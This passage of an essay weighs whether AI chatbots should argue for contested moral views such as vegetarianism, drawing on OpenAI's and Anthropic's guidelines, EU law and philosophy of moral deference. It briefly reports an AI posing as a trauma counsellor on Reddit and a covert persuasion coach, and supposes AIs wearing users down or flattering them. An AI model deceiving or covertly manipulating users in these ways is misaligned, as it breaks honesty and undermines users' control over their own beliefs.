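Other passages allow the model to do more. According to the text that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how users might respond if they noticed consequences they had overlooked or thought more carefully. Someone might regret an angry email, for example, or realise that a harder choice better serves their "deeper commitments". The model can raise such considerations when appropriate, but it must not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

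Much depends on how a model interprets "deeper commitments". Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason, which is the first step of Rachels's argument for vegetarianism. A model could conclude that nearly every meat-eater is acting against their own deeper commitments, and bring this up whenever one asks for a recipe. OpenAI also says the model shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, which would presumably rule this out. But it leaves borderline cases to the model, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so offer little guidance on difficult cases.

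### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on character and judgment than on rules, but it recommends much the same defaults. Claude should give balanced information on political questions and, like most professionals who deal with the public, not offer unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic reasons that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also criticises deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, so Claude can still share a view or call a claim false.

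The constitution includes a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. A chatbot that openly argues against eating meat would pass this test, but Teng and colleagues' covert "ethics dialogue coach" would fail it, as would the AI that posed as a trauma counsellor on Reddit.

The test is better at detecting secrecy than unfairness. A model could disclose that it was giving the user twenty facts, all supporting one side, and still pass. It could also pass while influencing people in ways it had not detected, such as by always putting the same position first.

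Anthropic accepts that people will rely on Claude for some of their beliefs, as they rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia. It thinks this is healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust in it would change with its reliability. The second condition is harder to meet, because Anthropic can make Claude more reliable but can't ensure that users would notice if it became less so. In Landes and colleagues' experiment, people followed moral advice just as closely from a chatbot that had recently given them absurd answers.

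Anthropic's constitution leaves more room for moral persuasion than OpenAI's text. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reflect and become wiser "by their own lights". It also hopes Claude will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help humans see further on ethics if Claude comes to see further than they do. OpenAI aims to assist humanity without shaping it, which seems to rule out such persuasion, at least unless the user asks for it.

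In Pourdavood's study, Claude Sonnet 4 usually leaned towards one view. But that model is older than the January 2026 constitution, so the result doesn't show how well the new text gets Claude to follow these defaults.

### Testing equal approval on a lopsided dispute

Both companies want balanced answers, but someone has to decide whether an answer is balanced. Stray thinks "objectivity" is too incoherent a concept to be useful for this, and would ask people on each side of the question whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Under this proposal, described earlier, the best answer is the one that the same share of each side approves, with that share as large as possible.

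This works well if both sides have reasonable positions, but it can go wrong if one side has much better evidence. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to refuse to vaccinate a healthy child. Part of the question is about values, such as how to weigh parents' freedom against the protection of other children. But some people who defend refusal also believe that vaccines cause autism, which is false. The approval rates below are invented.

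| Answer | Approval among critics of refusal | Approval among defenders of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Says vaccines don't cause autism and that refusal is wrong | 85% | 5% |
| Says vaccines don't cause autism, then gives both sides on freedom and protection | 75% | 35% |
| Says scientists are divided about autism, then gives both sides | 50% | 50% |

The third answer best meets the standard of equal approval, but it misinforms the user about the risk to the child. The obvious remedy is to reject inaccurate answers first and apply Stray's standard to the rest. Stray argues only that accuracy isn't enough by itself.

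But neither of the two remaining answers has equal approval from both sides. A developer could equalise approval of the second by making it worse for critics of refusal until only 35% of them approved, but that would help nobody. It would be better to compare the accurate answers by their approval on the side that likes each one less, and choose the one with the highest figure. Here that is the second answer, at 35%. In the earlier example about vegetarians and meat-eaters, this rule gives the same result as Stray's.

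The problem may also be smaller than the invented figures suggest. Stray would ask people whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and someone could say yes and still disagree with the rest of it. A parent who worries about autism might feel that an answer described the worry respectfully, even if it then explained why the evidence is against it. Researchers could survey people about real answers to find out how often they make this distinction.

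Under the amended rule, someone still has to judge accuracy. That is easy when the question is whether vaccines cause autism, but harder when it is how much a chicken suffers in a crowded shed, because experts may differ. When the facts are uncertain, a developer could require the answer to say so, and then use equal approval only for the moral part.

### What the law prohibits

European Union law limits these choices only slightly. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely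 to.

A separate clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

The ban clearly doesn't cover an AI that openly argues against eating meat using accurate facts. It might not cover one that lied about conditions on farms either, because a user who gave up meat as a result would be unlikely to suffer significant harm. The ban would be more likely to apply if a chatbot used deception to persuade someone to give away their savings or refuse medical treatment. The law therefore leaves most decisions about moral advocacy to developers.

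### What people want from a moral adviser

The developers' restraint seems to be broadly popular. OpenAI compared the public's views on how models should behave with its Model Spec by having both people and a language model rank replies, with the model ranking them according to the Model Spec. The rankings largely agreed. But OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model, so some of the agreement could come from the model having learned what people like rather than from the rules.

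In choice experiments, people preferred an AI to give only information but wanted a human expert to add a recommendation. This supports giving a balanced answer by default, although a preference about advice in general might not extend to every moral question. Someone who has read both sides of the euthanasia debate several times and still can't decide may want a recommendation more than another summary.

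Distrust may be part of the explanation. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, and they trusted advisers of either kind less when the advice was utilitarian. They also expected an AI to be more utilitarian than a person. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected more future disagreement with it than with a human adviser.

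People can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice. Landes and colleagues' participants followed an AI about as closely as a philosopher they rated as more reliable. A developer may therefore be wrong to assume that an AI's moral recommendations are fairly harmless because people are wary of them.

Asking an AI for facts without a recommendation doesn't protect people from influence, and may get them the kind of answer most likely to change their minds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, the most persuasive instruction was to use facts. People may be happy with this if they only dislike an AI telling them what to think. But surveys that ask only whether people want recommendations can't distinguish that view from a wish not to be influenced at all.

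It would help if researchers showed participants how their views had changed after talking to an AI, along with what it had said and left out, and then asked whether they were glad of the change. Users may be grateful to learn that the AI told them something true about broiler sheds, but probably not if they learn that it left out the best argument on the other side.

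## Arguments from epistemic autonomy

A user might be glad that an AI convinced them that eating chicken is wrong, yet be unable to explain why it is. Some philosophers would count that as a loss even if the new view were correct. Their concern is close to what others call epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by their own reasoning, including by deciding sensibly whom to trust.

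As an argument against moral advocacy by AI, it goes roughly like this:

1. People's moral views should rest on their own grasp of the reasons for them.
2. When an AI argues for a moral view, users tend to adopt the view without grasping the reasons.
3. An AI therefore shouldn't argue for moral views on contested questions.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone could accept both premises and still think the loss worth bearing if the new view stopped people from doing something terrible. So the first premise has to be that holding a moral view on trust is a serious fault, not just slightly worse than ideal.

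### Google Maps and Google Morals

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. A diner unsure whether animal suffering makes it wrong to order a steak could look up the answer. Most people happily follow Google Maps, but Howell thinks something would be wrong with following the moral app, even if we knew it was reliable.

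The philosopher Sarah McGrath gave a similar pair of examples in Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*. A driver who turns left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, tells him to seems sensible. A man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but gives it up because his wife says it's immoral seems odd. McGrath calls the second case pure deference, because the man already knows the facts about farming and relies only on his wife's moral judgment. Deferring to a history professor about which Nazi was the worst is different, because the professor knows more about what each of them did.

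McGrath thinks that ethics has right answers and that moral deference is acceptable in principle. Ethics differs from medicine because it is harder to find someone worth deferring to. Patients can often see whether a treatment worked, but to decide whether a utilitarian or a follower of Kant is the better guide to ethics, people have to use their own moral judgment, which is what they were hoping to improve on.

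*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of why moral deference looks suspicious: it means deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. The suspicion would then disappear if an AI were clearly better at ethics than its users, but those users would still need a way to know that it was.

McGrath suggests a partial check. If you have often disagreed with someone and later come round to their view after more thought, you have some reason to trust them where you still disagree. This check would work badly for a persuasive chatbot. If users came round because the chatbot kept arguing with them, its record would be evidence only that it is persuasive.

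### Understanding and character

Hills (2013) argues in *Moral Testimony* that a person who defers to others lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Suppose factory farming is wrong because of the suffering it causes. Someone who understands this can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in their own words, and work out what it implies for similar cases, such as farmed salmon. A man who defers to his wife about eating meat has only her verdict, so he would have to ask her again about the salmon.

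Hills also thinks understanding affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does it only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper does the right thing and may mean well, but isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

This standard would be hard for a developer to use on contested questions, because nobody can understand why something is wrong unless it *is* wrong. The developer would have to settle whether eating chicken is wrong before saying which users understood the ethics of it. Howell's example of Alastair suggests a more usable standard. Alastair has thought hard about ethics and can defend every judgment, but has reached the wrong view through a subtle mistake. Alastair therefore lacks understanding in Hills's sense, yet doesn't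 have the fault that bothers people about deference. On a contested question, a developer could at least ask whether users can defend their view with reasons they themselves find convincing.

Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with moral deference. He imagines Urkel, who knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions and has to ask Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad. Ursula is reliably kind and feels the right things but can't explain her actions well, yet she seems the better person. Howell concludes that the trouble with deference is its effect on character. A belief taken on trust may come without the feelings and motives that usually go with it, as when someone accepts a critic's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but has no wish to hear it.

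Hills replies that other moral beliefs can be just as cut off from feeling. A person might simply "see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Trusting a reliable source could also be the first step towards a better character, with the feelings coming later.

Howell denies that a loss of autonomy explains what is wrong with deference. People can freely choose to defer, and they depend on others for most of what they do. If epistemic autonomy includes deciding sensibly whom to trust, a user who defers to an AI for good reasons hasn't lost it. The best case for the first premise therefore rests on understanding and character.

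### Why taking advice can be right

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that people rely on each other's moral judgment all the time and are usually right to. In one example, a couple wonder whether it's fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. They would benefit if it were, and thinking further for themselves might only help them rationalise what they want, so they ask a friend they trust.

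Some people are also better than others at noticing particular wrongs. Sliwa compares this to reading an X-ray, which takes practice. A student from a minority group may recognise that a remark is racist when white classmates would think it merely tasteless, and the classmates may do well to accept that student's judgment.

Some cases make deference look bad. Sliwa describes a man who phones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child if doing so would ruin an expensive suit. It's disturbing that he needs to ask, but since he doesn't know, asking is the best thing he can do.

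Sliwa treats contested questions differently. In Sliwa's example, Eleanor has begun to have doubts about eating meat and accepts a trustworthy friend's word that it's wrong. Sliwa thinks this is a mistake, because thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about meat, and another equally trustworthy friend might have said the opposite. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them. Sliwa's defence of moral advice therefore doesn't cover the questions on which AI advocacy is most controversial.

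Chatbots could make Eleanor's mistake harder to notice. She might discover the disagreement by asking a second friend, but a second chatbot might well agree with the first, and she could take a contested question for a settled one.

David Enoch makes a stronger case for deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so they are sometimes obliged to defer to someone with better moral judgment. Suppose Eleanor gets hard moral questions right 60% of the time and her adviser gets them right 80% of the time. By deferring, she would halve her risk of error, from 40% to 20%. If she insisted on working everything out herself, other people or animals might suffer for her mistakes.

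Enoch still thinks something is fishy about moral deference. His explanation is that moral judgments usually come with emotions about the particular thing that is good or bad, and someone who defers may lack those emotions. For example, a person who gives up chicken because an AI says eating it is wrong may care about avoiding wrongdoing in general without caring about chickens.

This argument is hard to apply to AI because it relies on the 80% figure, and nobody has such a figure for contested questions, which have no agreed list of right answers to mark an adviser against. Eleanor therefore can't assume that the AI is more reliable than she is. She can't assume the reverse either, because, as Sliwa points out, people have no independent check on their own moral judgment. So it is unclear what Enoch's duty requires of her.

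Hills concludes that moral deference is usually less than ideal, but fine for children and for adults with good reason to distrust their own judgment. This is a reason for an AI to help people understand moral questions when it can, but it doesn't support a ban on advocacy without the second premise.

### Does argument replace understanding?

Howell counts a belief as deferential only if someone else's belief *sustains* it, so a person who has made an adviser's reasons their own is no longer deferring. Hills likewise does not object to moral advice that the listener critically assesses. If an AI sets out Rachels's argument about factory farming, users can understand and criticise it, but if the AI says only "it's wrong", they can only accept or reject the claim.

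Whether users take in the reasons is an empirical question. In experiments by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation worked about as well without reasons as with them. This suggests that many users don't take them in, although the reasons in those experiments were thin. Besides giving users new cases to judge, researchers could test the other abilities on Hills's list, for example by asking users a week later to explain their view in their own words. If users who had changed their minds did as well as people who had reached the same view without an AI, the second premise would look doubtful.

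The premise also assumes that users understood the reasons before the AI presented its argument. Many people eat meat because their parents did and have never had to defend it. An AI's argument may be the first time they consider any reasons. Users who have heard the argument should be compared with the same users had they not heard it, many of whom would be deferring to custom.

### How an AI differs from a friend, teacher or preacher

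Friends, teachers and preachers argue for moral views all the time, and few people think this alone violates anyone's autonomy. If advocacy by an AI is worse, the reason must be some difference between the AI and these people.

A chatbot talks with far more people than any preacher does. This scale is a good reason to worry about moral opinion becoming uniform, but it doesn't make any one user less able to follow an argument. A reader who thinks carefully about a bestselling book is no worse off because a million others have read it. Scale affects individual reasoning only indirectly. People often try out a new moral idea on friends, and friends who have been talking to the same chatbot may have fewer fresh objections to offer.

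A clear explanation is easier to understand, and so easier for users to make their own. But users can also take a polished answer as a sign of careful thought. That inference is reasonable when a person wrote the answer, because writing well takes a person some effort, but it is poor when a language model did, because the model can write an equally polished case for the other side a few seconds later.

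Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, sees an opportunity in people's tendency to sometimes trust automated systems more than they should. An AI might persuade someone who would reject similar arguments from a person. But if the arguments are similar, the additional persuasion comes from misplaced trust, which is what critics of AI advocacy fear. The evidence so far is more reassuring. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, believing that the persuader was an AI either made no difference or reduced persuasion.

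Knowledge of the user isn't a convincing difference between chatbots and friends either. Close friends know far more about a person than a chatbot usually does, and this tends to make their advice better. In the political experiments, giving models extra information about people added very little to their persuasiveness. However, while a user probably knows which friend is a vegan and which works for a poultry company, they can't easily tell which moral views a chatbot's training has led it to favour.

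An AI also has no stake in the answer. A friend who argues for vegetarianism has often given up meat, which is some evidence of sincerity, and will have to live with the effects on the friendship. But having no stake can be an advantage. McGrath cites Montaigne's idea that people in a quarrel might ask a passing stranger, and the couple in Sliwa's example wanted someone who wasn't paying for the wedding. A bigger problem is that the companies behind an AI do have stakes, because they want to keep their users and business customers. An app's developer may also have told the model which side to take, and users may not know this, whereas a congregation knows which church it's in.

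Perhaps the most important difference is that an AI has an unfair advantage in an argument. It can make twenty claims before the user has checked one, it never tires, and it can reply to almost anything. A user may abandon a sound view simply because they can't defend it on the spot, much as the students in Royzman and colleagues' study dropped reasons they still believed. Teachers also know more than their students, but at Riverside the teaching assistants raised points on both sides and about twenty other people could object.

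The unfair contest and the hidden interests both make an AI's advocacy worse for the individual user than a friend's. But a developer could avoid both by having the AI raise the best objections to its own case, say whether anyone has instructed it to take a side, and suggest that the user think it over for a few days. The second premise is therefore plausible for an AI that argues to win, but much less plausible for one that helps the user argue back.

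### Advisers that apply the user's own values

An artificial moral advisor is an AI designed or used to help people decide what is right. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) gives the example of Flora, who no longer knows what to order at a restaurant after hearing her friends disagree about climate change and animal welfare. She might be missing facts, such as whether fish feel pain. She might be unsure what her values imply, or she might have begun to doubt the values themselves. An advisor could help with the first two problems without telling her what to value.

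Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an adviser of this kind. As Liu and colleagues describe it, Flora would tell it her moral principles and it would work out which option fits them best, without being swayed by emotion or favouritism. Experts would set a few limits so that it never advised anyone to steal or kill. Howell would call Flora's reliance on it derivative deference, because the verdict comes from her own values. Howell thinks this is less troubling than taking a new value from someone else.

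Klincewicz describes an earlier design by Savulescu and Maslen in which users give each of their values a weight from 0 to 1. The AI then rates each option against each value, from −1 if the option compromises the value to 1 if it upholds it, and multiplies the rating by the value's weight.

Suppose Flora visits her grandmother, who has cooked a chicken for her. Flora assigns a weight of 0.6 to not harming others and 0.9 to family relationships. The ratings below are invented, and the totals assume the AI adds the weighted ratings.

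| Option | Not harming others | Family relationships | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the chicken | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| Decline it | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.24 |

The AI recommends eating the chicken. If Flora raised the weight on not harming others to 1, the totals would become −0.17 and −0.04, and the AI would recommend declining.

Flora chooses the weights but not the ratings. If the designers decided that chickens don't count as "others", both ratings in that column would be 0, and the AI would recommend eating the chicken whatever weight she gave to harm. The designers would have settled the contested moral question for her, through ratings she never saw. O'Neill and colleagues warn that nobody can keep outside influences out of such systems, and the ratings are one way they could get in.

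Klincewicz objects that an adviser tied to the user's values can't correct bad ones. He imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese man and does nothing. John might sincerely give justice the maximum weight and still do nothing, because he thinks Chinese people don't count in such situations. Klincewicz would prefer an AI that gave John arguments based on moral theories such as Kant's. This is a reasonable objection to an adviser that only applies the user's values, but John's case is easy because racism isn't a contested question. An AI that set out to correct users' views on meat-eating would be assuming that those views are wrong, which is the point in dispute.

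The design has psychological problems too. Liu and colleagues argue that people never have a bias-free moment in which to enter their true values, because they partly construct those values as each situation arises. A single event, such as seeing the video of George Floyd's murder, can also change what matters to them. They report Lara and Deckers's criticism that the user has too little to do. Flora could follow the recommendation without knowing how it relates to her values, and with repeated use she might get worse at making moral judgments (moral deskilling).

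Giubilini and Savulescu hope that an AI adviser will prompt users to reflect on their own values. For example, someone who says they want to be more altruistic might reconsider what they really value after hearing that they should give away most of their disposable income. Liu and colleagues add that users can reject the advice or get a second opinion. But if an adviser works only when users question its advice, it should probably be designed to encourage them to do so.

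### Questioners and disagreeing voices

Lara and Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant, which would examine the user's beliefs through dialogue instead of making recommendations. It might ask Flora why she would refuse to eat a dog but not a chicken, check her facts, and point out any answers that conflict. This is much closer to what Hills wants, because Flora has to do the explaining.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that a Socratic AI could be completely open about values, since something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. An AI that always asks meat-eaters about dogs, but never asks vegetarians about the animals that die when farmers harvest crops, is arguing for vegetarianism through its questions. Users may find this harder to resist than an explicit argument, because the conclusion will feel like their own.

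Volkman and Gabriels propose using several AI voices that disagree. Flora might hear a utilitarian, a Kantian and a religious traditionalist discuss what she should eat for lunch. Each could take a side openly, and the exchange would be fairer because she would hear objections she couldn't have thought of herself. The arrangement could also help with a fault that Lang finds in advisers built around one creed, which is that they will keep defending it in the same way however long they are used.

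It still matters who chooses the voices, and Flora may pick the one that tells her to order what she wanted anyway. Voices that run on the same model, like the five personas in the Moot app, may also share its blind spots.

Lang's own proposal is a personalised adviser that reasons together with the user. Its main difficulty is what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose Flora tells her adviser in January that she wants to become a vegetarian, but by June she is ordering chicken every week. If the adviser holds her to what she said in January, it may be enforcing a value she no longer has. If it adjusts to what she does now, it may mistake weakness of will for a change of mind and stop helping her with something she still cares about.

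Lang thinks the adviser should raise the discrepancy and work out with Flora which it is. OpenAI's example of the user who asks for a lava cake takes a similar approach. This seems right, but it requires the AI to know a lot about her. O'Neill and colleagues see collecting sensitive moral data as a problem in itself, and few people would want a company to keep a record of every time they fell short of their principles.

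Their remaining worry is that an assistant may lead users to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons. By that standard, an AI that questions Flora or lets her hear a disagreement does better than one that calculates an answer from her values, even though the latter is designed to respect those values most closely.

### Legitimate and illegitimate changes of values

Perhaps nobody should interfere with Flora's change between January and June. Lang notes that people accept many changes of values as genuine, which is partly why the law lets them revise their wills and divorce. An adviser that treated her January values as the real ones would be siding against the values she holds in June.

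*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. It argues that people's values are malleable and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how those values change. Developers therefore need to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

One plausible test of whether a change in someone's values is legitimate is how far the person directs it. If Flora thinks through the case against factory farming and comes to agree with it, the change is legitimate. If an AI brings up chickens every time she plans dinner until she gives in, the change is not legitimate, even if everything the AI said was true. If she trusts the AI and adopts its view without much thought, the case is somewhere in between, and the legitimacy of the change depends on whether she had good grounds for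 trusting the AI on that question.

Asking people whether they are happy with their new values may not show whether the influence was acceptable, because a process that changes someone's values can also change how they judge the process. A person whom an AI had worn down over several months might be sincerely grateful. It would be safer to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept. The user would then make the judgment that Anthropic's disclosure test leaves to Claude.

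Preventing a legitimate change in someone's values is wrong for much the same reason as causing an illegitimate one. Both take away the person's control over what they value. An AI would prevent a legitimate change if it refused to tell a meat-eater with doubts the case against factory farming, or told them their view was fine just to please them. Someone who would have changed their mind after hearing the argument loses a chance to correct what they might later see as a serious mistake.

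An AI that doesn't raise a moral question may not be preventing users from changing their minds about it. A librarian stops you from reading a book by pretending not to have it, but not by failing to suggest it. By this reasoning, an AI wrongs no one if it helps with a chicken curry recipe without raising the ethics of eating chicken. The comparison gets weaker as people spend more time with AI. If Flora used to plan meals with a vegan flatmate and now plans them with a chatbot, she may never hear an argument that she would have heard over dinner.

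### Which policies the argument rules out

A policy of declining to discuss moral questions is hard to defend on grounds of epistemic autonomy. It gives users no reasons to consider, and it can prevent a legitimate change of mind. The autonomy argument may even be a stronger objection to declining than to some kinds of advocacy.

The autonomy argument best supports a balanced answer that explains the reasons well enough for people to use them. Telling Flora that "some people value animal welfare while others prioritise tradition" gives her no reasons to weigh. She needs to know why anyone believes a chicken's pain matters, and how a thoughtful meat-eater would reply.

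The argument also allows an AI to give its view when asked. The danger is that users will accept the verdict without considering the reasons for it. An AI can reduce this danger by giving its reasons and the strongest objection before its verdict, and by saying clearly that informed people disagree. If Sliwa is right, knowing about this disagreement should stop users from taking the AI's word for it.

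The argument most clearly rules out unprompted advocacy. A user who asked for a curry recipe hasn't agreed to a debate, is likely to lose one whether or not they are right, and may not know whose interests the AI serves. The objection is weaker if the AI makes one brief remark and then gives the recipe, and it doesn't apply to reminding users of a commitment they asked for help keeping. Nor does it apply when someone asks an AI for the strongest case for vegetarianism. That person has chosen to test their own view, and an AI that refused would make it harder for them to think for themselves.

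## The case for advocacy when the right answer may already be known

Users have an interest in epistemic autonomy, but their moral mistakes often harm others more than themselves. If eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong, it is wrong because of what happens to the chickens. An AI that leaves meat-eaters to work this out at their own pace protects their autonomy while the harm to chickens continues.

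The best case for moral advocacy starts from the possibility that a contested question has a right answer that many reasonable people have missed. Their mistake harms people for as long as it lasts, and an AI that keeps giving balanced answers may prolong it. An AI with good grounds for thinking it knows the right answer should therefore argue for it, at least when the harm is serious.

### Slavery while people still disputed it

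If a chatbot had existed in London in 1787, when campaigners founded a society to abolish the slave trade, a merchant might have asked it whether investing in a slave ship was wrong. Many informed people thought it wasn't. They cited the Bible and property rights, and warned that France would take over the trade if Britain gave it up. A balanced answer would have presented these reasons alongside the abolitionists' and left the merchant to decide.

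Parliament did not ban the British slave trade until 1807, and did not vote to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833. If a more outspoken chatbot had brought the ban forward by a year, British ships might have carried tens of thousands fewer people across the Atlantic.

The balanced answer looks disgraceful in hindsight, but the example assumes the chatbot knew better than the merchant, and it's hard to see how it would have. Language models learn from existing text, and most of the text available in 1787 took slavery for granted. The chatbot's developer might well have had investors with money in sugar. If the developer had told it to argue for whatever it was confident about, it could have argued for the slave trade. A balanced answer would at least have put the abolitionists' case to people who had never heard it.

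Balance might also have done more good than the argument implies. One of the abolitionists' most effective publications was a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed how tightly the crew packed people below deck. Any fair answer to the merchant would have included that information. The Riverside students became more likely to condemn factory-farmed meat after hearing both sides. If one side has much better reasons, a balanced answer that states them properly will persuade some people, so the gain from advocacy is only what it achieves beyond that.

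### Proposals for AI and animals

Factory farming is the obvious modern candidate for such a mistake. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) reports that people raise and kill more than 200 billion vertebrate animals each year in crowded and unnatural conditions. That is about 25 times the human population. If most of these animals suffer, and their suffering counts for even a little, the total harm is enormous.

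The essay argues that chatbots have learned from human writing to overlook this harm. In October 2023, its authors asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse the ethical issues in a sentence about a farmer who poisons a neighbour's farm. When the farm held chickens, pigs or fish, GPT-4 usually discussed the harm to the neighbour and ignored the animals. By November 2025, ChatGPT also listed the suffering and death of the fish. When the authors asked GPT-5.1 for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues, it included animal welfare or cruelty in six of ten attempts, though never in the top three. Chatbots would still readily give recipes for cooking any animal except cats and dogs.

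People who eat fish can agree that an analysis of a mass poisoning should mention the fish, so adding them corrects an omission without taking a side. The complaint about recipes is weaker because it depends on the disputed question of whether a chicken recipe is as bad as a dog recipe.

The Nautilus essay doesn't ask AI to impose a diet. A domestic robot that always cooked vegan meals for a non-vegan family would interfere with the family's autonomy. It would also lose market share and fail to reduce suffering. But the essay considers it ethically problematic for the robot to serve as much factory-farmed meat as the family likes without question. It also argues that AI that plans meals for a school or a state hospital should "tilt the balance to some degree".

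The argument about market share protects the family only weakly, because it would no longer apply if every company's robot cooked the same way. Only the concern for autonomy would then remain. The way the robot influences the family's meals also matters. It could suggest a lentil dish and explain why, but secretly ordering a little less chicken each week would be manipulation.

Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align with the consideration of all sentient beings* (2026) describes three levels at which developers could take account of every being that can suffer or enjoy its life.

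- *Strong.* The AI gives the interests of all these beings real weight in its goals, even at a significant cost to its other goals.
- *Basic.* The AI avoids causing them significant suffering whenever it can do so without a significant sacrifice.
- *Minimal.* The AI changes only how it talks about animals, so that it doesn't trivialise their suffering or leave it out.

The organisation thinks the strong level is currently hard to implement widely, but that developers could adopt the other two now. The basic level would be easiest to apply when a user asks for any quick dinner, because the AI has to suggest something and chicken is no more neutral than chickpeas. It would be harder to apply when the user asks for chicken curry, because people who disagree about meat will also disagree about which sacrifices are significant. A vegan may think swapping the chicken for chickpeas is no sacrifice,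 while someone cooking their grandmother's recipe may think it ruins the dish.

Animal Ethics also argues that no way of training an AI is neutral, since leaving animals out is itself a moral choice. That is true, but including them is a moral choice too. The argument makes developers responsible for whichever default they choose, but it doesn't give them a reason to prefer one. They still need some evidence about which answer is right.

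### What could show that an answer is known

Agreement among people who study ethics for a living is one possible sign that the right answer is already known. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* covers 1,785 philosophers who took part in 2020. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48.0% | No, but eggs and milk are fine, 26.5%; no, and nor are animal products, 18.4% |
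| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester, without special circumstances? | Yes, 81.7% | No, 13.1% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75.1% | Yes, 17.7% |

By this standard, an AI has a much stronger case for arguing that early abortion is permissible and the death penalty is impermissible than for arguing against eating meat. Many people who would like a chatbot to argue for the interests of chickens would be alarmed if it campaigned on abortion.

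The question about meat was broad, however, and covered animals that had lived well. Specialists also tend to be stricter, as in the American survey described earlier. When surveyed specifically about factory-farmed meat, most ethicists condemn it. So the narrower claim that factory farming is wrong has much more expert support than vegetarianism in general.

This agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because philosophers are not a random sample of thoughtful people. In the PhilPapers survey, 67% leaned towards atheism and 19% towards belief in God, and religion is one of the main reasons people oppose abortion. If most philosophers believed in God, the figure for abortion might be very different, even with the same arguments available. Expert agreement is also most convincing when the experts would have found out if they were wrong, and ethicists get no warning comparable to the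 bridge collapse that may show an engineer that a theory is mistaken.

Another possible sign is that different moral theories lead to the same conclusion. The philosophers in the survey were split between deontology (32%), consequentialism (31%) and virtue ethics (37%), and some chose more than one. Yet philosophers in all three camps can condemn factory farming. Peter Singer argues that the suffering outweighs the benefits, Tom Regan argued that animals have rights, and a virtue ethicist might argue that cruelty is a vice. If all the main theories supported a conclusion, an AI could argue for it without knowing which theory was true.

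But philosophers often judge a theory by whether it supports the moral judgments they already hold. If they all start from the belief that cruelty to animals is wrong, it's no surprise that their theories agree about it. The agreement is also incomplete. Using a theory that bases morality on agreements between rational people, Peter Carruthers argued that animals have no direct moral standing because they can't be parties to an agreement.

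The history of moral change is a third kind of evidence. The abolition of slavery, votes for women and gay rights all extended moral concern to people whom the majority had left out, and animals could be next. But opponents of abortion say the same about the unborn. The pattern also depends on which changes people count as progress. Many of the Americans who campaigned against slavery or for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, and hardly anyone now considers Prohibition a great moral advance.

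People might be able to test the AI itself instead of its conclusions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. This test is part of a much bolder proposal that people eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. One of the blogger's reasons is that people might not believe an unwelcome moral truth from an AI, or might not act on it.

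The proposed test would measure skill at philosophy, which doesn't guarantee being right, since excellent philosophers already disagree about the ethics of eating meat. Bentham's Bulldog also wants AIs that sometimes hold moral views no person holds. People could learn the most from an AI about those views, but would also find them the hardest to check.

### The warning from eugenics

In the early twentieth century, eugenics would have done well on all of these tests except the last, which nobody could have run. Universities taught it and leading scientists supported it. Socialists and conservatives favoured it for different reasons, and its supporters saw it as the next stage of human progress. More than half of American states passed laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people without their consent. In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Doctors sterilised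 more than 60,000 Americans under such laws.

The Catholic Church was one of the most determined opponents, and many educated people thought the Church backward. In 1927, a chatbot that followed expert opinion would probably have treated the Church's objections as an error that education would correct, while one that gave balanced answers would have told users about them.

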